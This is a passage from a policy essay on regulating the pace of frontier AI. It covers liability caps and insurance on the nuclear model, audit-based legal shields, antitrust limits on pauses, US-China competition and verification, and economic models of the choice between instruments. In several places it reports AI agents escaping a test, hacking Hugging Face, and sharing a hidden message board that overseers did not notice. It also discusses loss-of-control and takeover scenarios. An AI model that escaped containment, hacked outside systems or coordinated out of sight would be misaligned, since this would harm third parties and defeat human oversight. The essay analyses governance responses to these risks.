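5. The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to give victims more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst US nuclear accident so far, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The industry pool has never paid out.

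The Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the American cap on liability for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that under ordinary tort law, victims might wait longer for compensation or get none.

### What AI proposals borrow from nuclear law

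Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying most of this for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Liability would be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from its customers or suppliers, and insurers could concentrate their money on one policy. Liability would also be capped, and insurance would be compulsory.

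Including events that could have been catastrophic but weren't is a useful change from the nuclear model, since it might cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The cap is harder to justify because a limit of $16.3 billion would reduce the most that a $500 billion company could lose by about 97%, making the judgment-proof problem much worse. Trout replies that a high cap would do little harm because safety efforts probably stop growing once the possible damages are large enough, but nobody knows how large that is for an AI developer.

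An industry pool would also work differently with so few members. To raise $15 billion, five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each. They would then have a strong reason to worry about one another's safety and would want to inspect one another, but direct rivals have more secrets to protect than power companies do. Nuclear plants also need a federal licence and have a specialised safety regulator, so the damage cap was never the main thing keeping them safe. Trout says insurance shouldn't replace regulation of AI either.

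### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

Ball proposed a different exchange in April 2025. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards for AI developers. A developer that chose to join would pick one of these bodies, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue it in tort for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour, or accidents with models the developer itself was using, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

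Ball wants several certifiers to compete because he thinks a single regulator would become slow and expensive. To stop them from competing by being lenient, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection. If a lax certifier has five clients, and each has a 2% chance per year of an accident serious enough to bring the certifier down, then each client has nearly a 10% chance per year of losing its protection, mostly because of another client's accident. That gives clients a good reason to avoid the certifier, unless they could quickly get certified somewhere else. The commission might also hesitate to expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits on the same day.

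California considered a version of this plan in SB 813, which originally made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses that aren't their fault. Certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, described itself as one of the few organisations qualified to become a certifier.

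By May 2025 the defence had become a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later removed the presumption too. The bill became law in September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text. California will approve expert auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a company can show the audit to a jury, but the jury can decide that it wasn't enough.

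### A shield for catastrophic harm

Illinois senator Bill Cunningham proposed a much simpler shield in February 2026. Under his SB 3444, a frontier developer that had published safety and transparency reports would be liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage, according to *OpenAI is backing an Illinois bill that would shield AI companies* (Shopifreaks, 2026). OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

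Under this rule, if a company was careless but not reckless and its model injured 99 people, they could sue under ordinary law, but if it injured 100, none of them could recover anything, provided the company had published its reports. The Price-Anderson Act also protects companies in a disaster, but it makes them buy insurance, share the cost and give up most of their defences first.

| Scheme | What the company does | Effect on claims |
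|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (nuclear) | Buys insurance, joins the industry pool, gives up most defences after a severe release | Capped at about $16.3 billion per reactor accident |
| Ball's proposal | Meets a private body's standards, with yearly audits | No tort claims over customers' misuse |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Gets its model certified | Certification defeats the claim unless misconduct was intentional |
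| SB 813, May 2025 | Gets its model certified | Court presumes reasonable care, but claimant can disprove it |
| SB 813, as enacted | Has an audit if it wants one | Audit counts as evidence |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes safety and transparency reports | No liability for critical harms unless intentional or reckless |

Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a very low standard and was unlikely to pass. It was still in committee in April. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports, and make developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child. In July, Illinois adopted a third bill, which requires yearly audits.

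### Whether the exchange is worthwhile

The best argument for a legal shield is that it would give companies certainty. AI companies don't know what precautions a jury will expect, and Ball worries that one bad ruling could set the US industry back by months while it competes with China. A published standard would let a company find out in advance what it had to do. Many US states already give some legal protection to companies whose products meet federal standards.

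Ball also hopes that protection from lawsuits will persuade developers to accept audits they could otherwise refuse. The first version of SB 813 offered this trade, but the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did lawyers who represent injured consumers. Business groups may have objected to other parts of it. Either way, a state doesn't need to reward audits if it can require them, as Illinois has done.

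The main drawback is weaker deterrence. Once a developer has its certificate, it gains nothing financially from a precaution that the certifier hasn't thought of, even if its own staff know the precaution would work. Ball considered limiting the shield to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million of property damage, and leaving developers liable in some form above that. This would keep most of the legal certainty for everyday misuse and still give companies some incentive to prevent disasters. SB 3444 does nearly the reverse, because its shield applies to large harms.

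Amodei's view that compliance shouldn't protect a company from liability fits the final version of SB 813 but conflicts with Ball's plan and SB 3444. His view makes sense when models change faster than laws, because a company could follow every rule written for last year's models and still be careless with this year's. It also leaves companies with the uncertainty that Ball wants to remove. An article in Lawfare takes a middle view, arguing that tort law should have a smaller role than regulation and that regulation would be preferable if policymakers could have only one.

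### Federal preemption

Under federal preemption, a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Most US tort law is state law, so a broadly worded preemption clause could block lawsuits over AI injuries as well as state safety rules. If Congress did not also create a federal right to sue, developers would gain a legal shield without taking on any obligations in return.

An attempt in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, without federal rules to replace theirs, failed. President Trump later signed an order meant to curtail state AI laws, but Parekh reports that Republican and Democratic states kept passing them. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation. An order can't abolish a state's tort law by itself, so Congress would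 be the greater threat to liability.

Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier AI but would accept federal law overriding state law on more ordinary matters, such as deepfakes and content labels. Ball would prefer a single national system, because a developer protected from lawsuits in one state could still be sued in another.

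Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes a broad federal shield less likely, though any bill still needs the president's signature. Some Democrats want to expand developers' liability instead. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

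## Competition between companies and between countries

A company that slows down by itself gives its rivals time to overtake it. According to *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, such a company risks losing the advantage of being first, customers who settle into a rival's products, and its investors' confidence. A law can slow every American developer at once, but many people argue that this would give China time to overtake the United States.

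### The race between two companies

Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 billion in profit. At equal speed, each earns $50 billion. If one slows down alone, it earns $20 billion and the faster one earns $80 billion. Each company that races also adds to the risk of a disaster, which costs both companies an expected $20 billion, whoever causes it. The results in billions of dollars, with company A's first, are:

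| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 10 and 10 | 60 and 0 |
| A slows | 0 and 60 | 50 and 50 |

By racing, A gains $30 billion in profit and bears $20 billion of extra risk, so it comes out $10 billion ahead whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and end up with $10 billion each when they could have had $50 billion. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A moratorium, speed limit or safety gate changes these payoffs if breaking the rule costs a company more than the $10 billion it gains by racing. If a violator has an even chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $20 billion, or the regulator must be able to stop the work. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation under SB 53 would make no difference. Liability can also change the payoffs if racing adds more than $10 billion to the damages a company expects to pay.

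Audits and disclosure only reveal what the other company is doing, which doesn't help in this example because A would race even if it knew that B had slowed down. But suppose the companies face the same choice every quarter for two years, and each slows down only as long as the other does. A company that cheats earns $60 billion a quarter until its rival notices, then $10 billion a quarter. Cheating pays only if it stays secret for at least seven of the eight quarters, so even a slow auditor could prevent cheating for most of the two years. The AI Futures Project thinks that risk assessments trusted by every company could let them ease off gradually in this way, though it calls the arrangement very fragile. If AI was already speeding up its own development, a secret head start of a few months might be enough to win outright.

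Information would also be more useful if racing alone were less attractive. If racing alone brought in only $40 billion, perhaps because customers and governments turned against the one company that refused to slow down, each company would prefer to slow down as long as the other did. Proof that the other had slowed down might then be enough to persuade it to do the same. Hassabis and Amodei have described their own preferences in roughly these terms, but a company that intended to cheat would also benefit from claiming to have those preferences.

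AI companies don't start from equal positions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A rule that kept companies in their current positions would favor the leader over those trying to catch up.

### What competitors may agree on

Companies could agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without weighing their benefits. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public.

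Each company may still decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic has done. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can probably share reports of dangerous incidents and do some safety research jointly, as long as they don't share prices or product plans. Promising each other not to train above a certain level, or not to release a model before a certain date, is much riskier legally because it directly limits what they compete on.

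Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. Another Lawfare article argues that the possibility of an investigation can deter cautious companies from working together on safety. It suggests that Congress create a safe harbor, perhaps modelled on the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. A close copy of that exemption would help companies warn one another about rogue agents, but it wouldn't let them agree on a pace of development unless Congress also permitted such agreements.

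The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Getting that answer would be quicker than passing a new law but would give companies less protection, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. In September Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They have good reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to delay new models could also protect the leading companies from competition and keep prices high. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting an exemption to safety measures approved by a government agency and making it expire after a year or two.

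A legal speed limit avoids most of the problem because companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. OpenAI's latest proposal lacks this advantage. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Parekh notes, they named no government role and no means of enforcement. If companies set such limits by agreement, they would take on the legal risk of coordinating and still be unable to stop a competitor from cheating.

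### The China objection

Even a law that bound every American company would not bind Chinese ones. Opponents of a slowdown argue that China would use the time to catch up and then overtake the US. The country with the best AI might gain a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, weapons and economic power. On this view, making American industry slower and more careful would only let a less careful government build the best AI first.

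Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) expects the competition to depend largely on which country innovates and spreads its AI around the world fastest.

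Some supporters of pacing also worry about authoritarian states taking the lead in AI. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. He would slow development while keeping export controls on chips, to protect the lead that a slowdown would reduce.

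How long the US could slow down without losing its lead over China depends on the size of that lead. The AI Futures Project puts the current gap in capability at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* assumes a gap of three to six months, and cites a Bloomberg summary in which Hassabis put it at about six. These estimates of the current gap are imprecise because companies in both countries have models they haven't released.

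The lead in chips appears to be longer than the lead in models. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions further, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. If these controls work, China would find it harder to exploit an American slowdown than the short gap between models suggests.

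### How an American slowdown could slow China

The AI Futures Project expects the catch-up to take longer than the current gap because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones. If China covered a 4-month gap in 12 months, it would be moving at a third of its present speed. For an 8-month gap, the figure is two thirds. Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the American delay and *v* China's speed as a fraction of its normal speed. The lead that remains is

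$$L - v\,d.$$

A 60-day waiting period might delay superintelligence by about four months, on the estimate by Gould and Bostock. If China's speed fell as it would under a full American halt, that delay would cost the US a third of its lead:

| Lead now | Lead left if China keeps its full speed | Lead left if China slows as much as under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None | 2.7 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
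| 8 months | 4 months | 5.3 months |

Chinese companies can learn from American models mainly through distillation and theft. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Thieves could take a model's weights, which would give them the whole model at once, or the algorithms behind it. If American companies had weaker models and fewer new methods, there would be less to copy or steal.

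Theft is also the basis for an argument that racing could lose the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a foreign government, so if one of them raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately afterwards. A company that slowed down and used the time to improve security could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. This is a good argument for combining a slowdown with better security, but a weak one for a slowdown alone.

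The figures in the right-hand column depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Reuters reported in November that one American official said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If those two people are right, Chinese companies could replace much of what they copy with their own research.

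The risk of copying also depends on the type of slowdown. Most waiting periods don't apply to customers, so a Chinese company with an ordinary account could start copying a new model on the first day. Requiring AI companies to spend 70% of their compute on customers wouldn't prevent copying either, unless they checked who those customers were. Anthropic bans companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate, but the ban works only if Anthropic can identify them.

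The AI Futures Project proposes that the US speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. That would require American intelligence agencies to know how good China's unreleased models were, and companies to be able to accelerate development quickly. The group also hopes that China might slow down voluntarily, because its government also wants AI development to be safe. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the race will have no winners. Someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to be equally dangerous whoever builds it has little reason to value a lead for its own sake.

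### Foreign developers and open models

Any of these rules would reach foreign companies mainly through things the US or its allies control, such as chips, cloud services and access to customers. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because people can keep using their copies after the law changes.

| Rule | Foreign developers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Stops training at home, and abroad only where the US controls the chips | Cannot remove the copies people already have |
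| Speed limit | Cannot easily restrict a foreign company's internal research | May let a developer use someone else's open model during a wait |
| Audit duty | Can be a condition of selling in the country | Lets auditors test the model, but not see how the developer trained it |
| Liability | Works if the company has assets that a court can seize | May leave victims able to sue only whoever deployed the model |

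A moratorium could restrict foreign research only through an international agreement or by cutting off the supply of chips. It would also have a limited effect at home, because small groups could keep improving existing open models without a large training run. A law against possessing dangerous models, like the Sanders–Casar bill, would in principle apply to those groups, but the government would have trouble finding them all.

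A waiting period has a loophole if it covers only a company's own models. Suppose a law made an American company wait nine months before using its own new model for research. If Chinese open models were six months behind, the company could download one that was better than its own nine-month-old model, and the wait would hold its research back by only about six months' worth of capability. The AI Futures Project avoids this by applying its nine-month rule to every model, including new Chinese ones.

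Audit requirements in a large market can bind foreign companies that want to sell there. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market even if the developer is based elsewhere. Parekh reports that Amodei intends his principles to apply to state and foreign laws too. But a government can't pressure a company by threatening to cut off its customers if the company gives its model away and doesn't need sales there. Auditors could still test a published model, though they couldn't tell from it whether the developer had a more dangerous one in its own data centre.

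The effect of liability depends partly on where a developer keeps its assets. An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay for harm in the US if the company does enough business there, but the victims may never collect if its assets are in China. A local business that deployed the model may be easier to sue. The EU's new product liability rules partly address this problem by letting people claim from the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU, but there may be no importer if a criminal downloaded the model for free.

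### Checking an agreement between countries

The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough to check how American companies use compute. An agreement with China would have to work even if a government was helping to cheat. A government can control physical access to its data centres, tamper with measuring equipment, or interfere with the supply chain for that equipment. The group therefore wants verification built into hardware, such as network taps that monitor the traffic between chips.

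It also suggests modifying data centres so that the chips can run models but not train them. Inspectors could check the modifications without having to judge the purpose of every computing job. Without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while to convince the other that it had stopped.

Inspectors would also need to find undeclared chips, which the group calls "dark compute". If an agreement let each country use 5% of its compute for capability research, a country that hid another 5% would double its research compute. Governments could make hiding chips harder by tracking them from the factory before an agreement starts, but chips already in unknown locations would remain a problem.

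The two countries would have to agree on inspectors and give them more access than a domestic auditor might need. If the agreement collapsed, a large stock of chips could go back to research at once. In its international plan, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably so that each side could destroy the other's chips if that happened. The threat might keep an agreement stable, but it could be dangerous if one side mistakenly thought the other was cheating.

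The group thinks that, in return, an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time, compared with at most a year or so if the US slowed down alone.

The LessWrong post proposes a rule that is easier to check, under which companies in both countries would delay their next releases by two weeks, then add two weeks to the delay after each release until it reached a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The first six delays would total 42 weeks. The post compares this with nuclear arms treaties, which set limits and timetables instead of demanding that both sides disarm at once. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it spent the extra weeks testing that model or using it to build the next one, so the scheme would slow public releases more reliably than research.

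### Where diplomacy stands

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but their planned dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a November dialogue after a three-day summit in Washington in September. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

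By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A break-in by runaway agents like OpenAI's could easily be mistaken for one if the victim were a Chinese government network. The hotline could prevent that mistake, but only if the company noticed the break-in promptly, which OpenAI failed to do in July, and told its government.

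Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it doesn't restrict how either country develops its models. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A broader group signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reports that the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the Call covers only some of the companies whose pace matters most.

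On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that dangers on the scale Amodei describes need more than coordination among democracies. It calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification that draws on experience with arms control, and for a body with wide international legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would have little power over frontier AI unless the US and China accepted its decisions, and their current agreements don't oblige either country to let anyone inspect a data centre.

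## The instruments compared on the same tests

A rule's value depends on the kind of harm it is meant to prevent, whether it binds one country or several. Economists developed two relevant theories long before frontier AI existed. One compares making companies pay for accidents with regulating them in advance, and the other compares capping a harmful activity with taxing it.

### Paying for harm or preventing it by rule

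The law professor Steven Shavell identified four things that decide between liability and regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that a law journal published the following year, lists them:

- whether companies or the government know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- what each system costs to run

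He concluded that liability suits most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a model. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society would want it to minimise *x + p(x)h*. If victims sue with probability *q* and the company owns *y*, liability leads it to minimise

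$$x + p(x)\,q\,\min(h, y)$$

instead, so it takes too little care whenever victims might not sue or it couldn't pay in full. A regulator can simply order more care, but it doesn't know each company's *h* and has to set one standard for everybody.

Suppose an accident would cost $400 million at one developer and $10 billion at another, and that spending *x* million dollars on care cuts the chance of an accident to 1/*x*. The best amounts to spend are $20 million and $100 million. The best single standard is about $72 million, which is too high for one developer and too low for the other. The total cost of care and expected harm, in millions of dollars, is:

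| Share of the harm developers expect to pay | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both, with the best standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 240 | 288 | 240 |
| 64% | 246 | 288 | 245 |
| 25% | 300 | 288 | 288 |
| 10% | 417 | 288 | 288 |

When developers expect to pay 64% of damages, the best standard to combine with liability is only $20 million, because the threat of damages already makes the riskier developer spend $80 million. When they expect to pay 25% or less, liability is too weak to add anything to the standard. Shavell proves more generally that using both is best unless liability is either perfect or very weak.

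Frontier AI developers know their models better than any official does, which favors liability, but they may not know how dangerous those models are. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't, so a standard can correct companies that underestimate it. A government that received incident reports from every developer might have such knowledge.

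Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because nobody pays for a court case until someone gets hurt. But court cases are expensive, and regulation is unusually cheap to run when it covers only about five companies.

Shavell (2008) explains in the encyclopedia entry *liability for accidents* that negligence law controls how carefully a company does something but not how much of it the company does, because courts judge only care. He mentions research and development as an activity that courts would find hard to include in the negligence standard. A developer could therefore take reasonable care with each model and still produce new models faster than anyone could cope with, without being liable for negligence. Strict liability would discourage this, as long as the developer expected to pay damages.

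### Capping research or taxing it

Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities* is the classic treatment of the other choice. As Pizer, in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains, a tax fixes what companies pay for each extra unit of an activity but leaves the amount of it uncertain. A cap fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain. Let *c* be how steeply the cost of cutting back rises as companies cut further, *b* how steeply the benefit of further cuts falls, and *σ²* the regulator's uncertainty about the cost. The advantage of a tax over a cap is then

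$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(c-b)}{2c^2}.$$

A tax is better when *c* is larger than *b*, and a cap is better when *b* is larger, because a small error in the amount could then do a lot of damage.

Suppose a regulator sets a tax that it expects to cut a company's research compute from 66 units to 20. If research is three times as valuable to the company as the regulator thought, and demand for compute falls linearly as the price rises, the company will use 51 units. That might be tolerable if harm rises gradually with research, but not if it rises sharply somewhere between 20 and 51 units. A cap would have held research at 20 units, though at a much higher cost to the company than the regulator intended. For this reason, felipecalerof recommends caps for catastrophic risks and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as unemployment.

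The argument for taxes over quotas is weaker for AI than for carbon, where most economists prefer taxes. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, explains that climate damage depends on the accumulated stock of carbon, so the damage from each extra tonne hardly changes within a year. AI capability accumulates too, but a single year of research can change it enormously. Quotas are also more attractive when a stock decays slowly (Karp and Hoel 2001), and knowledge of how to build a powerful model hardly decays at all.

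More fundamentally, Weitzman assumed regulators could put probabilities on the possible costs and damages, which nobody can do convincingly for frontier AI. Hill finds that when regulators know nothing specific about how steeply costs rise, the best permit system beats the best tax. This gives some support to limits on research compute, though more to a limit on the industry's total than to a separate cap for each company.

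### All the instruments side by side

The dates for SB 27 in this table assume that California passes the bill as introduced.

| Instrument | Acts on | Before or after harm | What someone must measure | Who pays | How soon it could start | How it ends | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Training, sometimes research | Before | Chips and large training runs | Developers, and people who wait for the benefits | Once Congress passes a law | On a date or condition, perhaps with a jump in capability | Nobody agrees when to resume |
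| Waiting period | A new model's work on its successors | Before | The model's age and tasks | Developers | In use at Anthropic; April 2027 under SB 27 | The new model joins the research | The wait is too short to matter |
| Research compute cap | Amount of research | Before | The use of every chip | Developers | Once auditors can check compute records | Chips return to research at once | Companies relabel research |
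| Research compute tax | Price of research | Before | The use of every chip | Developers | Once records and a tax law exist | Government cuts the rate | Companies pay and carry on |
| Cap on capability gains | Results of research | Before | Benchmark scores | Developers | July 2027 under SB 27, if the state chooses | Regulator raises the cap | Companies dispute or game the scores |
| Safety gate | Models that fail a test | Before | Test results | Mostly developers that fail | In use at OpenAI | The model passes | The test misses the danger |
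| Spending disclosure | Outside pressure on companies | Before | Compute, money or staff | Developers, partly in lost secrecy | As soon as a company agrees | Reports stop, but rivals keep what they learned | Nobody acts on the figures |
| Audit | Claims and practices | Mostly before | Evidence against a standard | Developers or donors | In use; required in Illinois from 2028 | Company or legislature withdraws access | Auditor lacks access or independence |
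| Liability | Expected cost of harm | After, though the threat works earlier | Harm, its cause and often care | Developers that lose in court | Already law; broad strict liability would probably need a statute | Courts or legislatures change the rule | Company can't pay, or nobody can sue |
| Compulsory insurance | Cost of carrying risk | Premiums before, claims after | Risk of an accident | Developers | Once there is a law and a willing insurer | Legislature drops the requirement | Losses exceed the cover |

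Most of the rules already in use are voluntary or don't cover the pace of development. The stricter speed limits need measurements that regulators can't yet make, and these limits won't be available quickly in an emergency unless someone starts building the necessary records beforehand.

It also matters whether a rule applies to a model or to a company. Ball argued in 2025 that rules should apply to companies, because developers update their models almost weekly and a definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. Several older thresholds, for example, missed the first "reasoning" models, which owed much of their ability to later training. His argument favors company-wide compute caps and audits over waiting periods, which depend on a clear line between one model and the next.

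### Three harms, three rankings

In the first case, a developer's agents escape during a test and do $200 million of damage to another company. In the second, AI gradually lowers the annual wages of 10 million people by $1,000 each, or $10 billion in total. In the third, a company suddenly and permanently loses control of a system far more capable than today's.

| Instrument | $200 million break-in | $10 billion a year in lost wages | Loss of control |
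|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Costs far more than it saves | Leaves existing models in use | Strongest, if it covers research and lasts |
| Waiting period | Little effect, since testing continues | Delays later models a little | Gives time to find flaws before they spread |
| Research compute cap | Little effect | Slows later models | Buys time, whatever the tests show |
| Research compute tax | Little effect | Slows later models and raises money | Weak if companies are willing to pay |
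| Cap on capability gains | Little effect | Slows later models | Useful if scores track the danger |
| Safety gate | Can require a stronger sandbox | No obvious test to fail | Only as good as the test |
| Spending disclosure | Little effect | Shows use by customers, not who lost income | Can reveal neglect but stops nothing |
| Audit | Can find logs that nobody reads | Little to check | Can warn, if someone will act |
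| Liability | Works well | Usually no legal claim | No use afterwards, little deterrence before |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays the victim and may bring inspections | Doesn't apply | Can't pay, though inspections might help |

Liability ranks first for the break-in because a large developer can afford $200 million, the victim knows it has lost something, and the developer is best placed to decide how to secure its own tests. Audits probably rank second, because a victim can sue only after someone traces the attack. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, which the company discovered only after the models hacked Hugging Face. A less alert victim might never have known whom to sue.

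The ranking changes if the same accident is much bigger. The internet takeover that Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its origin might be just as obvious, but the developer would probably be insolvent before most victims were paid anything. Preventing the escape would matter much more than compensating victims, so safety gates and audits would rank above liability.

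Liability does worst on the lost wages. Nobody would hire a lawyer over $1,000, and the law doesn't generally compensate workers because a new product competes with them. Liability does better with small losses from something unlawful, such as deception, because a state attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone. The harm from lost wages grows smoothly, so Weitzman's reasoning favors a tax. felipecalerof would tax the use of AI at a rate that rises with the model's capability, because he assumes stronger models are more likely to replace workers than to help them. If the evidence showed otherwise, he would use a flat rate or no tax. Companies could avoid a high rate by running open-weight models themselves, which limits how much the tax could achieve.

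Some speed limits could make the wage losses worse. A rule that moved 70% of compute to customers would use more chips to run models that can already replace people, at least until slower research offset this. Someone worried mainly about jobs might therefore reasonably oppose the rule that someone worried about loss of control wants most.

For loss of control, the order depends on how much warning there would be. If tests reliably detect the danger, a safety gate is cheapest. If they don't, a cap on research compute is safer because it applies regardless. felipecalerof, who generally prefers slowing down to pausing, accepts that a pause could still be right in some circumstances:

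- harm jumps suddenly as capability rises
- extra time near the dangerous level is not much more useful than time before it
- no good indicator shows where the danger begins
- preparation would take too long to fit into a slowdown

The first and third may well be true of loss of control, but they are very hard to establish beforehand. People who agree on all the economics can therefore still disagree about a moratorium.

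How quickly an instrument responds also matters. Leicht points out that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. As one remedy, felipecalerof suggests an automatic circuit-breaker that would slow development as soon as some measurement crossed a threshold. It would act faster than a committee, but it would be only as reliable as the measurement.

### Rules that need one another, and rules that conflict

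A safety gate needs many of the same means of enforcement as a moratorium. If a company may not train large models until it has installed certain safeguards, someone must be able to confirm that none of its data centres is training one before then. Lifland therefore argues that every pacing rule his group has seriously considered, including those about safeguards, requires the ability to restrict the inputs to AI research. A gate restricts a careful company less than a constant compute cap would, but it has to be just as enforceable.

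Audits need penalties to be effective. Amodei compared evaluators at Anthropic to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Compulsory insurance similarly needs liability, since an insurer has nothing to cover if nobody can sue.

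Other combinations undermine each other. Strong liability discourages candid disclosure, and a legal shield for companies that pass an audit makes damages less frightening.

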